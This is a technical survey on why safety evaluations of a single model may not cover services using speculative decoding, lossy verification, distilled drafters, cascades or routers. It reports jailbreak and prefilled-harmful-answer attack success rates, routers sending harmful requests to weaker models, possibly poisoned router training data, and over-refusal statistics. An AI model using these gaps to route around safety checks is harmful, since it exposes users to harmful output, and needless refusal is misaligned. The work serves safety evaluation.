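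WoosukKwon measured this effect on speed in vLLM with the EAGLE-3 drafter. At a target temperature of 0.8, each target pass produced an average of 3.11 tokens when the drafter used the same temperature and 2.66 when it was greedy. At temperature zero, the two averages were equal. Another contributor to the discussion said that two other serving programs, TensorRT-LLM and TGI, also drafted greedily regardless of the target's temperature.

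Comparing answers byte by byte is no longer useful above temperature zero. Two independent draws from the target model in the example give the same first token only 82% of the time, and over hundreds of tokens almost no two answers match. Fixing the seed does not help, because speculative decoding uses the random numbers differently from ordinary decoding. Of the three TAIS criteria, only the two that compare rates can still be used, and they need many sampled answers.

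### The example at different temperatures

In the three-token example, a greedy evaluation of the target would record a refusal every time, because "I" is always the most likely token. At temperature 1, the same model opens with "Sure" 8% of the time, with or without a drafter. Exact verification reproduces the target's distribution under whichever of these settings the operator chooses, so greedy results carry over to a greedy service and sampled results to a sampled service, but greedy results cannot predict how a sampled service will behave.

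Lossy verification makes the effect of temperature much less predictable. *SpecCascade*, which *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* uses as an example, accepts any draft token in a min-p set. The table shows how often the answer opens with "Sure" when the base of the set is 0.05. The figures are for software that computes the set after applying the target's temperature, keeps the drafter at temperature 1, and redraws rejected tokens from the drafter.

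| Target temperature | Target alone, or exact verification | Target alone with min-p sampling | Lossy min-p rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 78% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.2% | 78% |
| 2 | 20.6% | 20.6% | 70% |

Under the lossy rule, "Sure" is just outside the allowed set at a temperature of 0.80 and never appears. At 0.81, it enters the set, and the drafter's preference determines how often it appears. When the target uses ordinary min-p sampling, "Sure" enters the set at the same temperature, but with a probability of only about 5%. A tester who checked the lossy system only at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 0.7 would find no compliant openings, and could wrongly conclude that it was safer than the target at every temperature.

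If the software instead computed the set before applying the temperature, "Sure" would be in the set at every temperature, and the system would open with it 78% of the time even at a temperature of 0.5. The drafter's temperature also matters under this rule, because a greedy drafter would propose "Sure" every time, and at a target temperature of 1 the system would always accept it.

### How refusals vary with temperature and seed

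Real models behave like the example on some prompts and are almost perfectly consistent on others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this on 876 harmful requests from two benchmarks. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A language model labeled each answer as a refusal, compliance or partial help. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the five seeds did not all produce the same label.

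| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These figures include changes between a refusal and a partly helpful answer, so they overstate how often a model switched between refusing and fully complying. But five seeds can easily miss an unlikely answer. If a model complied with a request 8% of the time, only about a third of five-sample tests would contain both a refusal and a compliant answer.

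The changes at temperature zero seem to conflict with Kadadekar's results, where new seeds altered nothing. Both studies used vLLM, but Larsen generated answers in batches, which can change the rounding. Kadadekar's software read the server's counters before and after each request, which suggests that it sent requests one at a time. A busy server running the models in Kadadekar's study might therefore show more variation than the study did. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero came from noise in the judge alone.

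Instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and the self-harm group is very small, but the pattern is plausible because models probably respond more consistently to requests that are clearly harmful.

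Larsen also asked how many samples a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This advice suits a tester who wants to know what a model usually does, but for safety the less common label may be the important one. In the three-token example, the most common answer is a refusal at every temperature in the table, and identifying it more reliably would not reveal the 8% of answers that comply.

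In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested refusals at higher temperatures. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, selected those that each model refused under greedy decoding, and sampled ten answers to each. At temperature 2.0, the models still gave a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average (range 84.0% to 97.9%). Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts had at least one coherent answer among the ten that did not refuse.

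The second result shows that the risk is uneven across prompts. If every refused prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten samples. The observed share was much lower, so a minority of prompts must account for most of the risk. Part of the gap arises because the 8.1% includes incoherent answers, which the ten-sample measure excludes.

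The average refusal rate may change by less than these figures suggest. Howard and colleagues followed only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so they could not observe sampling adding refusals on prompts that the model otherwise answers. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, though less coherent answers may partly explain this. About half of Howard and colleagues' prompts were requests that a model should answer, so some of the lost refusals may have been improvements.

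A temperature of 2.0 is extreme for a chat service. One contributor to WoosukKwon's discussion suggested 0.7 as a common choice, and a greedy test should be less misleading at that temperature. But the gap between greedy and sampled results remains at ordinary temperatures. When Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to most requests, although its greedy answers were almost all safe.

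Operators can also change the service to fit the greedy test. Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, generates a short greedy answer and compares it with a list of refusal openings. If the answer matches one, the user receives it. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the requested temperature.

At temperature 2.0, the method raised the share of greedy refusals that the service kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. For prompts that the model did not refuse, it added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time, and at least 98.1% of those prompts still received ordinary sampled answers. In the three-token example, the gate would find "I" and return the refusal every time. The gate cannot help with a harmful request that the model answers under greedy decoding, because the service then samples as usual. The gate should also work with exact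 speculative decoding, which reproduces both the greedy answer and the sampled one.

### Evidence for speculative decoding above zero

Tests that compare a target's safety with and without a drafter are rare at any temperature. Kadadekar surveyed the main speculative decoding papers, two industry benchmarks and the test suites of four serving programs, and found only one other source with paired safety rates. That source describes the method designed to change the target's behaviour, and its tests also ran at temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues tested their partial remedy for lossy rules at temperatures up to 1, but those tests do not measure whether ordinary exact verification preserves refusals in sampled output.

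The case for exact verification in a sampled service therefore rests on the proof, tests of the acceptance code, and accuracy comparisons. Accuracy comparisons can be coarse, as LiuXiaoxuanPKU's mathematics benchmark shows. At temperature zero, speculation with a table-lookup drafter lowered the score from 79% to 77%, although the greedy answers should have been the same apart from rounding. At temperature 1, the score changed by only one point. The contributor noted that the sampled results were sometimes better and sometimes worse with speculation, and judged that the code looked correct overall.

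## Draft models and how much of their behaviour reaches the user

Developers train draft models for speed, which depends on how many draft tokens the target model accepts. Exact verification keeps a draft model's tendencies out of the output, so developers have little reason to test whether it refuses harmful requests. Those tendencies matter when a service relaxes the acceptance rule, lets the draft model answer alone, or uses it to make the target model safer.

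### How drafters learn to imitate the target

The simplest drafter is a small language model that could also answer by itself. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *DistillSpec*, improve such drafters through knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". Here the teacher is the target. In one version, the drafter writes answers to training prompts, the target computes its own next-token distribution p at every position, and training moves the drafter's distribution q closer to p. The aim is a higher acceptance rate, which for a given prompt is

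acceptance rate = 1 − E[Σ TVₜ] / E[number of tokens].

TVₜ is the total variation distance between p and q at position t, and the averages are taken over answers that the target would generate. Distillation made speculative decoding 10% to 45% faster. A related method, *LK Losses* (2026), trains drafters directly for acceptance, which is highest when q equals p.

Other drafters attach to the target model, read its internal states and cannot work without it. *Medusa* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds several small prediction heads to the target's last layer, each of which guesses a token further ahead. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes multi-token prediction, in which the heads form a chain and each also reads the internal state of the head before it. The drafter in *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a single network layer that combines information from the target's lower,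 middle and upper layers. It was trained on about 530,000 chat prompts with answers generated by the target.

Block drafters propose many tokens at once. The one in *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) has five layers, takes the target's internal states as input and fills in 15 tokens in a single pass. Its training set contained about 800,000 prompts, again with the target's own answers. Even good drafters often propose tokens that the target rejects. According to *Arbora* (2026), a successor called DFlash2 proposes 15 tokens per step for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which accepts 4.03 on average.

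### Why a good imitation may not refuse

All these methods reward agreement averaged over the training text, and a few tokens in rare answers barely affect that average. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request and every answer has 500 tokens. A drafter that matched the target everywhere except on the first token of each refusal, where it always proposed the start of a compliant answer, would lose only two accepted tokens per million. Training would probably not correct this, and an engineer watching the acceptance rate would probably not notice it. DFlash's training does give extra weight to early tokens, but only to those early in each draft block, and the blocks start at random points in the answer.

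Drafters that read the target's internal states may do better than this example suggests, because those states carry information about whether a request is harmful. The drafter may therefore be able to detect that the target is about to refuse. In EAGLE-3 and DFlash, the target also produces the first token of the answer as it processes the prompt. If that token settles whether the model refuses, the drafter cannot affect the decision, even under a lossy rule. But the first token may not settle it. An answer that begins with "I" can continue with "can't" or "can", and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies. Li, Wei and colleagues did not evaluate the quality of EAGLE-3's output because strict acceptance made that unnecessary for their purposes. A speed test cannot show how the drafter handles harmful requests.

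### What distilled models inherit

Several recent studies have tested whether distillation preserves safety behaviour, but all of them tested distilled models that answer alone, not drafters whose output a target model checks. Their results are most relevant to small models that could serve either as drafters or on their own, and have little relevance to prediction heads, which can't answer alone.

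Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small chat models from larger ones of the same families. The students already refused most harmful requests, and the training data were ordinary instructions with human-written answers. The training objective gave equal weight to matching those answers and matching the teacher's probabilities. For each student, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where its safety fell most. In these runs, training used each model's usual chat format.

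| Student | Test | Before training | Same data, no teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training on the same data without a teacher did as much damage as distillation, so the teacher's influence was probably not the main cause. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the format of the student's prompts, since training without special chat markers usually did less harm. Their follow-up on Llama and Gemma complicates this explanation, because no success rate rose by more than 2.3 percentage points when teacher and student used different formats, even if the student used the chat format.

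Training on refusals does not necessarily help either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on them. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. After training, the students' unsafe rates rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, though the last increase could be chance. About a third of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions of sensitive topics rather than plain refusals. Removing these from the training data lowered the unsafe rate for two of the students, so the choice of examples seems to matter a lot.

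Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information less often than ordinary chat models in one attack (49.7% against 96.5%), but refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5%. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that a student learned safety behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, without also learning the excessive refusals. Distillation can therefore preserve, weaken or strengthen safety, and testing the teacher does not show which has happened.

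### How a drafter's behaviour reaches the output

Under exact verification, none of the draft model's behaviour reaches the user. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from seven kinds of jailbreak. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to an average of 65% of the attacks when it worked alone, and the figure was the same under exact speculative decoding with a drafter of either 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

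Lossy rules let some of the drafter's behaviour reach the user. Xu and colleagues also tested SpecReason, in which the drafter writes a whole reasoning step and the target grades it from 0 to 9. The system keeps a step if its grade is high enough, even if the target would have written something else. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time with the smaller drafter and 59% with the larger one. With roughly 100 prompts for most attacks, this gap is unlikely to be chance, so changing the drafter probably changed the system's safety.

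When the small model answers a request alone, as it can in a cascade or behind a router, its behaviour reaches the user in full.

Drafter training can also change the target. Cai and colleagues' Medusa-1 leaves the target's weights frozen, while their Medusa-2 trains the target together with the new heads for extra speed. Zhou and colleagues recommend distilling a large model into a smaller target, then distilling a still smaller drafter from that target. Exact verification then reproduces the behaviour of the retrained or distilled target, so an evaluation of the original model does not cover the service.

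### Replacing the drafter after the evaluation

Operators have good reasons to update drafters. Chen, Liang and Liu found that a DFlash drafter trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. Brief further training on 1,600 examples raised its average number of tokens per step from 3.61 to 6.05 on one long-document question-answering test. Zhou and colleagues mention another method that adapts the drafter as users' queries change.

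With exact verification, updating the draft model does not require a new safety evaluation of the target. The operator should still check the software, because a new kind of draft model may use different verification code.

With lossy verification, the evaluation applies only to the drafter that the testers used. In the three-token example, the target opens with "Sure" 8% of the time and the drafter 70% of the time, so a system that weights them equally opens with "Sure" 39% of the time. A new drafter that chose "Sure" 95% of the time would raise this to about 52%, and one that matched the target would lower it to 8%. The operator could switch to either drafter without changing the target or the acceptance rule. A higher acceptance rate on ordinary traffic would not show which drafter the operator had switched to.

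### Using a small model to make a large one safer

Some systems deliberately let the small model influence the output. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, address a weakness of many chat models, which often continue a harmful answer if an attacker supplies its first words. Retraining a large model to recover from such openings is expensive, so they retrained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and used it both to draft text and to steer the output towards safe answers.

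The system gives each candidate token the score

score(x) = (1 − α) × p(x) + α × q(x),

where p comes from the large model, q from the small one, and α sets the small model's influence. The method switches between two modes. In normal use, α is 0.3 for the Llama 2 models, and the candidates are mainly tokens that both models rank highly. After every seven tokens, the software computes the share that the small model drafted and the combined system accepted. A low share suggests that the models disagree about whether to comply. The software then raises α to 0.8 and considers the top ten tokens from either model, so that a refusal can win even if the large model ranks it low.

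Suppose an attacker has supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The large model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.05 and a harmful continuation 0.95, while the small model gives them 0.90 and 0.10. In the normal mode, the refusal scores 0.305 and the continuation 0.695, so greedy decoding continues the harmful answer. In the safety mode, the refusal scores 0.73, so greedy decoding selects it.

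Wang and colleagues tested this with 330 harmful requests, each followed by the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. The attack success rate fell from 34.2% to 5.8% for Llama 2 7B, from 32.4% to 5.5% for Llama 2 13B, and from 68.8% to 10.3% for Vicuna. Another type of jailbreak still succeeded against Vicuna 18% of the time, compared with 4% under an existing defence.

On a small sample of prompts, the time per token fell by 8% for Vicuna, 11% for Llama 2 7B and 29% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama 2 7B's false refusals rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, as scored by a language-model judge. A cruder count based on set phrases rose from 26.8% to 30.4%. The loss of ability was clearer, with the larger Llama model's score on school mathematics falling from 32.3% to 26.5%.

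### Adding a safety check to verification

Xu and colleagues' SafeSpec builds on SpecReason. The drafter writes a segment of text, and the target grades its quality. In the same pass, a small added network called the safety head uses the target's internal state at the end of the segment to estimate whether the text is safe. If the segment is rated safe but low in quality, the target rewrites it.

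If the segment looks unsafe, the system deletes it and inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary. The drafter then writes 20 alternatives, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score. Repeated sampling helps because a jailbreak rarely makes a safe continuation impossible. If each attempt had a 10% chance of being safe, 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of including at least one safe continuation. The reminder raises that chance further. Attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 44% of the time without it and 7% of the time with the full system.

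The table gives the main results for Qwen3-32B with the 1.7-billion-parameter drafter. Speed is measured on harmless mathematics and science questions, relative to the target running alone.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 65% | 1% | 1.00× |
| Exact speculative decoding | 65% | 1% | 1.38× |
| SpecReason | 67% | 8% | 2.14× |
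| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 2.06× |

The paper's headline claim of a 15% reduction in attack success is the 15-percentage-point gap between SafeSpec and the best competing defence, which let through 22% of attacks. Compared with the undefended target, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SafeSpec cut attack success from 51% to 7% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 12%.

Under attack, recovering from unsafe segments slowed SafeSpec to 0.87 times the speed of the target alone. A simpler version that refused as soon as the safety head flagged a segment stopped almost all attacks, but it also refused 73% of the harmless XSTest requests. The safety head therefore raises many false alarms, and the system depends on the second attempt to correct them.

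The attack results may somewhat overstate how well SafeSpec resists jailbreaks. The safety head's training data included one of the seven jailbreak methods, although with different requests. All seven methods also predate SafeSpec, so the test does not measure how well it resists an attacker who tries to fool the safety head.

Both of these systems are designed to behave differently from the large model, so an evaluation of that model alone does not transfer to them. Using the Qwen3-32B results for SafeSpec would overstate successful attacks about ninefold and understate refusals of harmless requests tenfold. Testing the small model separately would not help either, because the output follows neither model's distribution. Testers need to evaluate the complete combination, with the drafter and settings that the service uses, on both harmful and harmless requests. They also need to repeat the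 test when a setting changes. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, raising the safety threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 blocked more attacks but considerably increased false refusals.

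## Cascades and routers: when a different model answers

In speculative decoding, the target model checks every proposal, even under a lossy rule. Speculative cascades, which choose between models at every token, are a form of this lossy verification. In other cascades and behind routers, a different model can write the whole answer, and the evaluated model may never receive the request. The service's harm rate therefore depends on which harmful requests each model answers.

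### From the models' harm rates to the system's

Suppose testers send a set of harmful requests to a service that uses a router. The share that receive a harmful answer is

system harm rate = Σ sₘ × hₘ,

where the sum runs over the models, sₘ is the chance that a request from the set reaches model m, and hₘ is that model's harm rate on the requests it receives.

Operators usually know how their router divides all traffic, but sₘ describes how it divides harmful requests, which can be very different. Suppose one model complies with 1% of harmful requests and a weaker one with 40%, and the router sends 20% of all traffic to the weaker model. Using the traffic shares gives an estimated compliance rate of 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.40, or about 9%. But if the router sends 90% of the harmful requests to the weaker model, the true rate is 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.40, or about 36%.

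The operator would not see the problem in its traffic figures. If one request in 100 is harmful, the weaker model could receive only 20% of 100,000 requests but 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The shares can also change after a test if the router keeps learning from live use, as GPT-5's did.

Often only one model in the pool has a published evaluation. The gap between that model and the system is

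system harm rate − evaluated model's harm rate = d × (g − e).

Here d is the share of harmful requests diverted to other models, g is those models' harm rate on the diverted requests, and e is the rate the evaluated model would have had on the same requests. In the example, if the stronger model is the evaluated one, d is 0.90 and g − e is 0.39, so the system's harm rate is 35 percentage points higher than the evaluated model's. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) uses the same identity to compare routers with the best single model in a pool.

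Since g and e both lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed d. If an operator can show that other models answer at most 1% of harmful requests, the system's harm rate is within one percentage point of the evaluated model's, even if the other models are untested. Showing this requires measuring the share among harmful requests, not all traffic.

### Which requests each model receives

The other term, hₘ, is also easy to get wrong, because a model's harm rate on the requests it receives can differ from its average on a benchmark. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 harmful prompts and each fails on 10, with no overlap. A router that sends every prompt to a model that handles it safely has a harm rate of 0%, while one that sends each of the 20 prompts to the model that fails on it has a harm rate of 20%. Both routers can send 50 prompts to each model, so the models' average harm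 rates and the routing shares aren't enough to distinguish them.

Real models differ enough for the choice of model to affect safety. Bhatti and Vaddina used HELM Safety's published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests, and drew 200 random pools of five models. On average, the best single model in a pool had a harm rate of 10.6%. Choosing a model at random for each request gave 32.7%, and choosing perfectly for each request, knowing how every model had answered, gave 2.9%.

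A pool member's safety is also hard to guess from its general caution. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. The same decomposition applies to refusals of harmless requests, but each model's share may differ because the router may divide those requests differently. A service can therefore refuse too many harmless requests and also comply with too many harmful ones, if its router sends harmless but alarming requests to a strict model and harmful requests to a permissive one.

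### Where early routers sent harmful requests

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) measured how routers direct harmful requests. The tests date from April 2025 and used models that are now old. Routers from the open project RouteLLM received 50 requests from AdvBench and chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B. On its own, Mistral-7B complied with all the plainly worded harmful requests and GPT-4o with none, so the combined system's harm rate is the share of requests that went to Mistral-7B.

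| Router | Harmful requests sent to GPT-4o | Implied harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4% | 96% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B classifier | 48% | 52% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

None of the three routers did better than random choice. The matrix factorization router sent GPT-4o only two of the 50 harmful requests, but sent it all of a set of simple arithmetic problems that the weaker model could also solve. An operator who evaluated GPT-4o and saw it receive plenty of traffic could easily have believed that the evaluation covered the service.

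Of two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock platform, one sent 10% of the harmful requests to the stronger of two Claude models, and the other sent 69.3% to the stronger of two Llama models. (Since 69.3% of 50 is not a whole number, the second test must have used a different set of requests or reported an average.) Kassem and colleagues did not report how often the weaker models complied, so the systems' harm rates are unknown. The 10% share would be harmless if the weaker Claude model reliably refused such requests.

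The open routers' training data probably explains their choices. They learned from about 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and from 120,000 synthetic examples. For each request, the router estimates the chance that the stronger model's answer would win, and uses that model only if the chance exceeds a threshold. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 such votes from Chatbot Arena and found that refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for normal answers. When compared directly with a normal answer, these refusals won only 4% of the time.

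If the stronger model refuses a harmful request and the weaker one complies, votes like these train the router to treat the stronger model as not worth its cost. Consistent with this, Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests routed to Mistral-7B closely resembled examples in the training data. They suggest that someone may have planted such examples, but ordinary votes could have had the same effect. Pasch also found that voters judged refusals less harshly when the request was clearly sensitive, so the penalty may be smaller for requests as blunt as AdvBench's.

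The threshold also affects which model answers. On a general benchmark, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced the share of mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o from 100% to 0%. Kassem and colleagues tested harmful requests only at the default threshold, so an operator who changed it to save money could not rely on the shares in the table.

### Predicting usefulness and security separately

More recent work confirms that routers built to find good answers don't reliably find safe ones. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), the largest of these studies, ran 12 open models, with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, on 38,869 queries. About half of the queries tested usefulness, through subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. The rest tested security, which covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, privacy, stereotypes and fairness.

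The models ranked quite differently on security and usefulness. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised in computer security, ranked first on security and ninth on usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth on security and fourth on usefulness. A router that learns which models give the most useful answers will therefore often choose a less secure one.

The limit on answer length also mattered. Each model answered every query under 12 limits, most of which the prompt also stated as an instruction. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, usefulness rose from 10.4% at the tightest limit to 79.4% at about 4,000 tokens, while security peaked at 120 tokens, which is enough for a refusal but not a detailed answer. Some routers choose both the model and the limit. *R2-Router* (2026), for example, prompts the model to use at most a given number of tokens, and can also give each model its own system prompt (standing instructions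 placed before the user's message). A safety evaluation of the same model with no length limit or a different system prompt may not predict how it behaves behind such a router.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues' own router, SCRouter, predicts the usefulness and the security of each option separately. A small classifier estimates the probability w that the request is a security matter, and the router computes

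score = (1 − w) × predicted usefulness + w × predicted security.

The router then subtracts a penalty for cost, whose weight the operator sets. Suppose that, for a harmful request, model A has a predicted usefulness of 0.80 and a predicted security of 0.50, and model B has 0.60 and 0.95. If the classifier recognises the request and sets w, the weight on security, to 0.9, model B scores higher before the cost penalty, by 0.92 to 0.53. If the classifier misses the request and sets w to 0.1, model A scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.64. Because of the cost penalty, a change in one model's price can also change which model answers a harmful request.

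The study scores routers on a scale where 0 means performing as well as random selection at the same cost and 100 means performing as well as a perfect choice for every query. The table gives results on queries from the same sources as the training data and on 2,753 queries from new sources. SCRouter-M is the medium-sized version of SCRouter, and the other four are earlier routers.

| Router | Usefulness, same sources | Security, same sources | Usefulness, new sources | Security, new sources |
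|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter-M | 52.9 | 70.9 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| MIRT | 32.4 | 17.6 | 25.8 | −15.4 |

On new sources, R2-Router kept about two thirds of its advantage in usefulness but chose secure answers no better than random selection. MIRT did worse than random on security. An operator who checked only usefulness would have missed both failures.

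A score of 0.3 means that the router recovered almost none of the security it could have gained by choosing well. The harm rate is a separate measure, and it could still be low if most models in the pool were safe. Harmful requests made up less than a third of the security queries, so the scores are weak evidence about refusals in particular.

SCRouter depends on recognising security queries. Its classifier identified 99.6% of those from familiar sources and 74.2% of those from new sources, so the router treated about a quarter of the latter like ordinary requests. Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe SCRouter as a way to control cost and "not a safety guarantee".

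### Routing unfamiliar kinds of request

Given the drop on new sources, a safety-aware router may not beat the simpler policy of using one safe model for everything. Bhatti and Vaddina (October 2026) show that the answer depends on how researchers pick the single model for comparison. At least one large routing benchmark picks the model that scored best on the test data. An operator can't do this, because they must choose a model before the requests arrive.

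They measured how much this hindsight matters by training routers on part of the HELM Safety data and testing them on the rest. When they split the requests at random, picking the comparison model on the test data lowered its harm rate by 0.003 to 0.030 (0.3 to 3 percentage points), depending on the number of models in the pool. When they held out whole categories of harm for testing, picking that way lowered the rate by 0.045 to 0.113. The table shows average harm rates from one experiment with held-out categories.

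| Models in the pool | Best model, chosen on the test data | Best model, chosen on the training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks harmful at every pool size when compared with the first column of harm rates, but slightly helpful when compared with the second. With 44 models, at least one happened to give no harmful answers in each group of test requests, so the comparison model chosen with hindsight had a harm rate of zero, and no router could have had a lower one.

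Little of even the router's small advantage came from matching requests with models. The training procedure could choose how much weight the router gave to its prediction for each request and how much to each model's average. On held-out categories, it nearly always chose the averages, so the router sent every request to one model. In most pools, an operator would have picked the same model from the training data. Under random splits, the router did divide requests between models, and its average harm rate was lower than even that of the comparison model chosen with hindsight.

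Harm is much easier to predict for familiar kinds of request. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how often the router gave a higher risk score to a request that a model answered harmfully than to one it answered safely. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. The router got it right 86% of the time with random train-test splits, but 65% of the time on categories held out of training. A router's good safety results on known types of attack may therefore not carry over to new ones.

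If a router sends every request to one model, an evaluation of that model covers the service. However, the operator has to confirm from the server's records which model it is, since retraining the router on different data could lead it to pick a different one.

The size of the hindsight effect varies a lot. It was large on only one of the seven safety datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined. With all 44 models in the pool, it was 11.3 percentage points when a harmful verdict from either of two automatic judges counted, but 1.2 points when the GPT judge alone decided. Removing copyright requests reduced the extra effect of holding out categories in two-model pools from 4.1 points to 1.1. Choosing on the test data can only make the comparison model look better, so the direction of the effect is certain, but the HELM Safety figures are not a good guide to its size on other datasets.

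### What a cascade does with a refusal

In a cascade, a deferral rule determines whether to return the first model's answer or call the next model. The simplest rule, which *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses, calls the next model when the first model has low confidence in its answer. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites an earlier result in which a cascade of this kind used its strongest model up to 82.5% less. At that rate, the first model writes most of what users read, although the strongest model has probably had the most thorough safety evaluation.

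For a harmful request, the result depends on how the rule handles refusals and harmful answers. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two models' harm rates, and suppose the models fail independently. The table gives the four extreme cases, first for two models that each comply 5% of the time, then for a cheap model that complies 40% of the time followed by a strong one that complies 1%.

| Deferral rule | System harm rate | 5%, then 5% | 40%, then 1% |
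|---|---|---|---|
| Returns both refusals and harmful answers | h₁ | 5% | 40% |
| Passes on refusals, returns harmful answers | h₁ + (1 − h₁) × h₂ | 9.75% | 40.6% |
| Returns refusals, passes on harmful answers | h₁ × h₂ | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| Passes on both | h₂ | 5% | 1% |

If the rule treats a refusal as a poor answer, the system passes a refused harmful request to the next model, which may comply. Two models that each comply 5% of the time, independently, then form a system that complies 9.75% of the time, almost twice the rate measured for either model alone. With five such models in a row, the rate would be 22.6%. If the system accepts both refusals and harmful answers from the first model, that model alone determines the harm rate.

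The last column shows that a safe second model helps little when the rule returns harmful answers. The cheap model answers 40% of requests harmfully, and those requests never reach the strong model. The strong model's low harm rate affects only the requests that the cheap model refused, so we can learn almost nothing about this service's safety from evaluating the strong model. A rule that recognised harmful answers and sent those requests to the strong model would make the cascade safer than either model.

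Assuming that the models fail independently is a simplification. If both models always comply with the same 5% of requests and no others, passing refusals to the other model leaves the rate at 5%. If they comply with entirely different requests, the rate rises to 10%. Real rules also fall between the extremes in the table. A rule that passes on half of all refusals and returns every harmful answer would give 7.4% for the two equal models, if they fail independently.

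Whether a cascade keeps the small model's refusal depends on how it scores answers. For generated text, *Language Model Cascades* (2024) starts from the probability that the small model assigned to its whole answer, which favours short answers. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95, the total probability is 0.60 for a 10-token refusal and about 0.00004 for a 200-token answer. A rule that uses the total would probably keep firm, short refusals and defer long answers, including harmful ones, to the next model. A rule that uses the average per token would give both answers in this example the same score.

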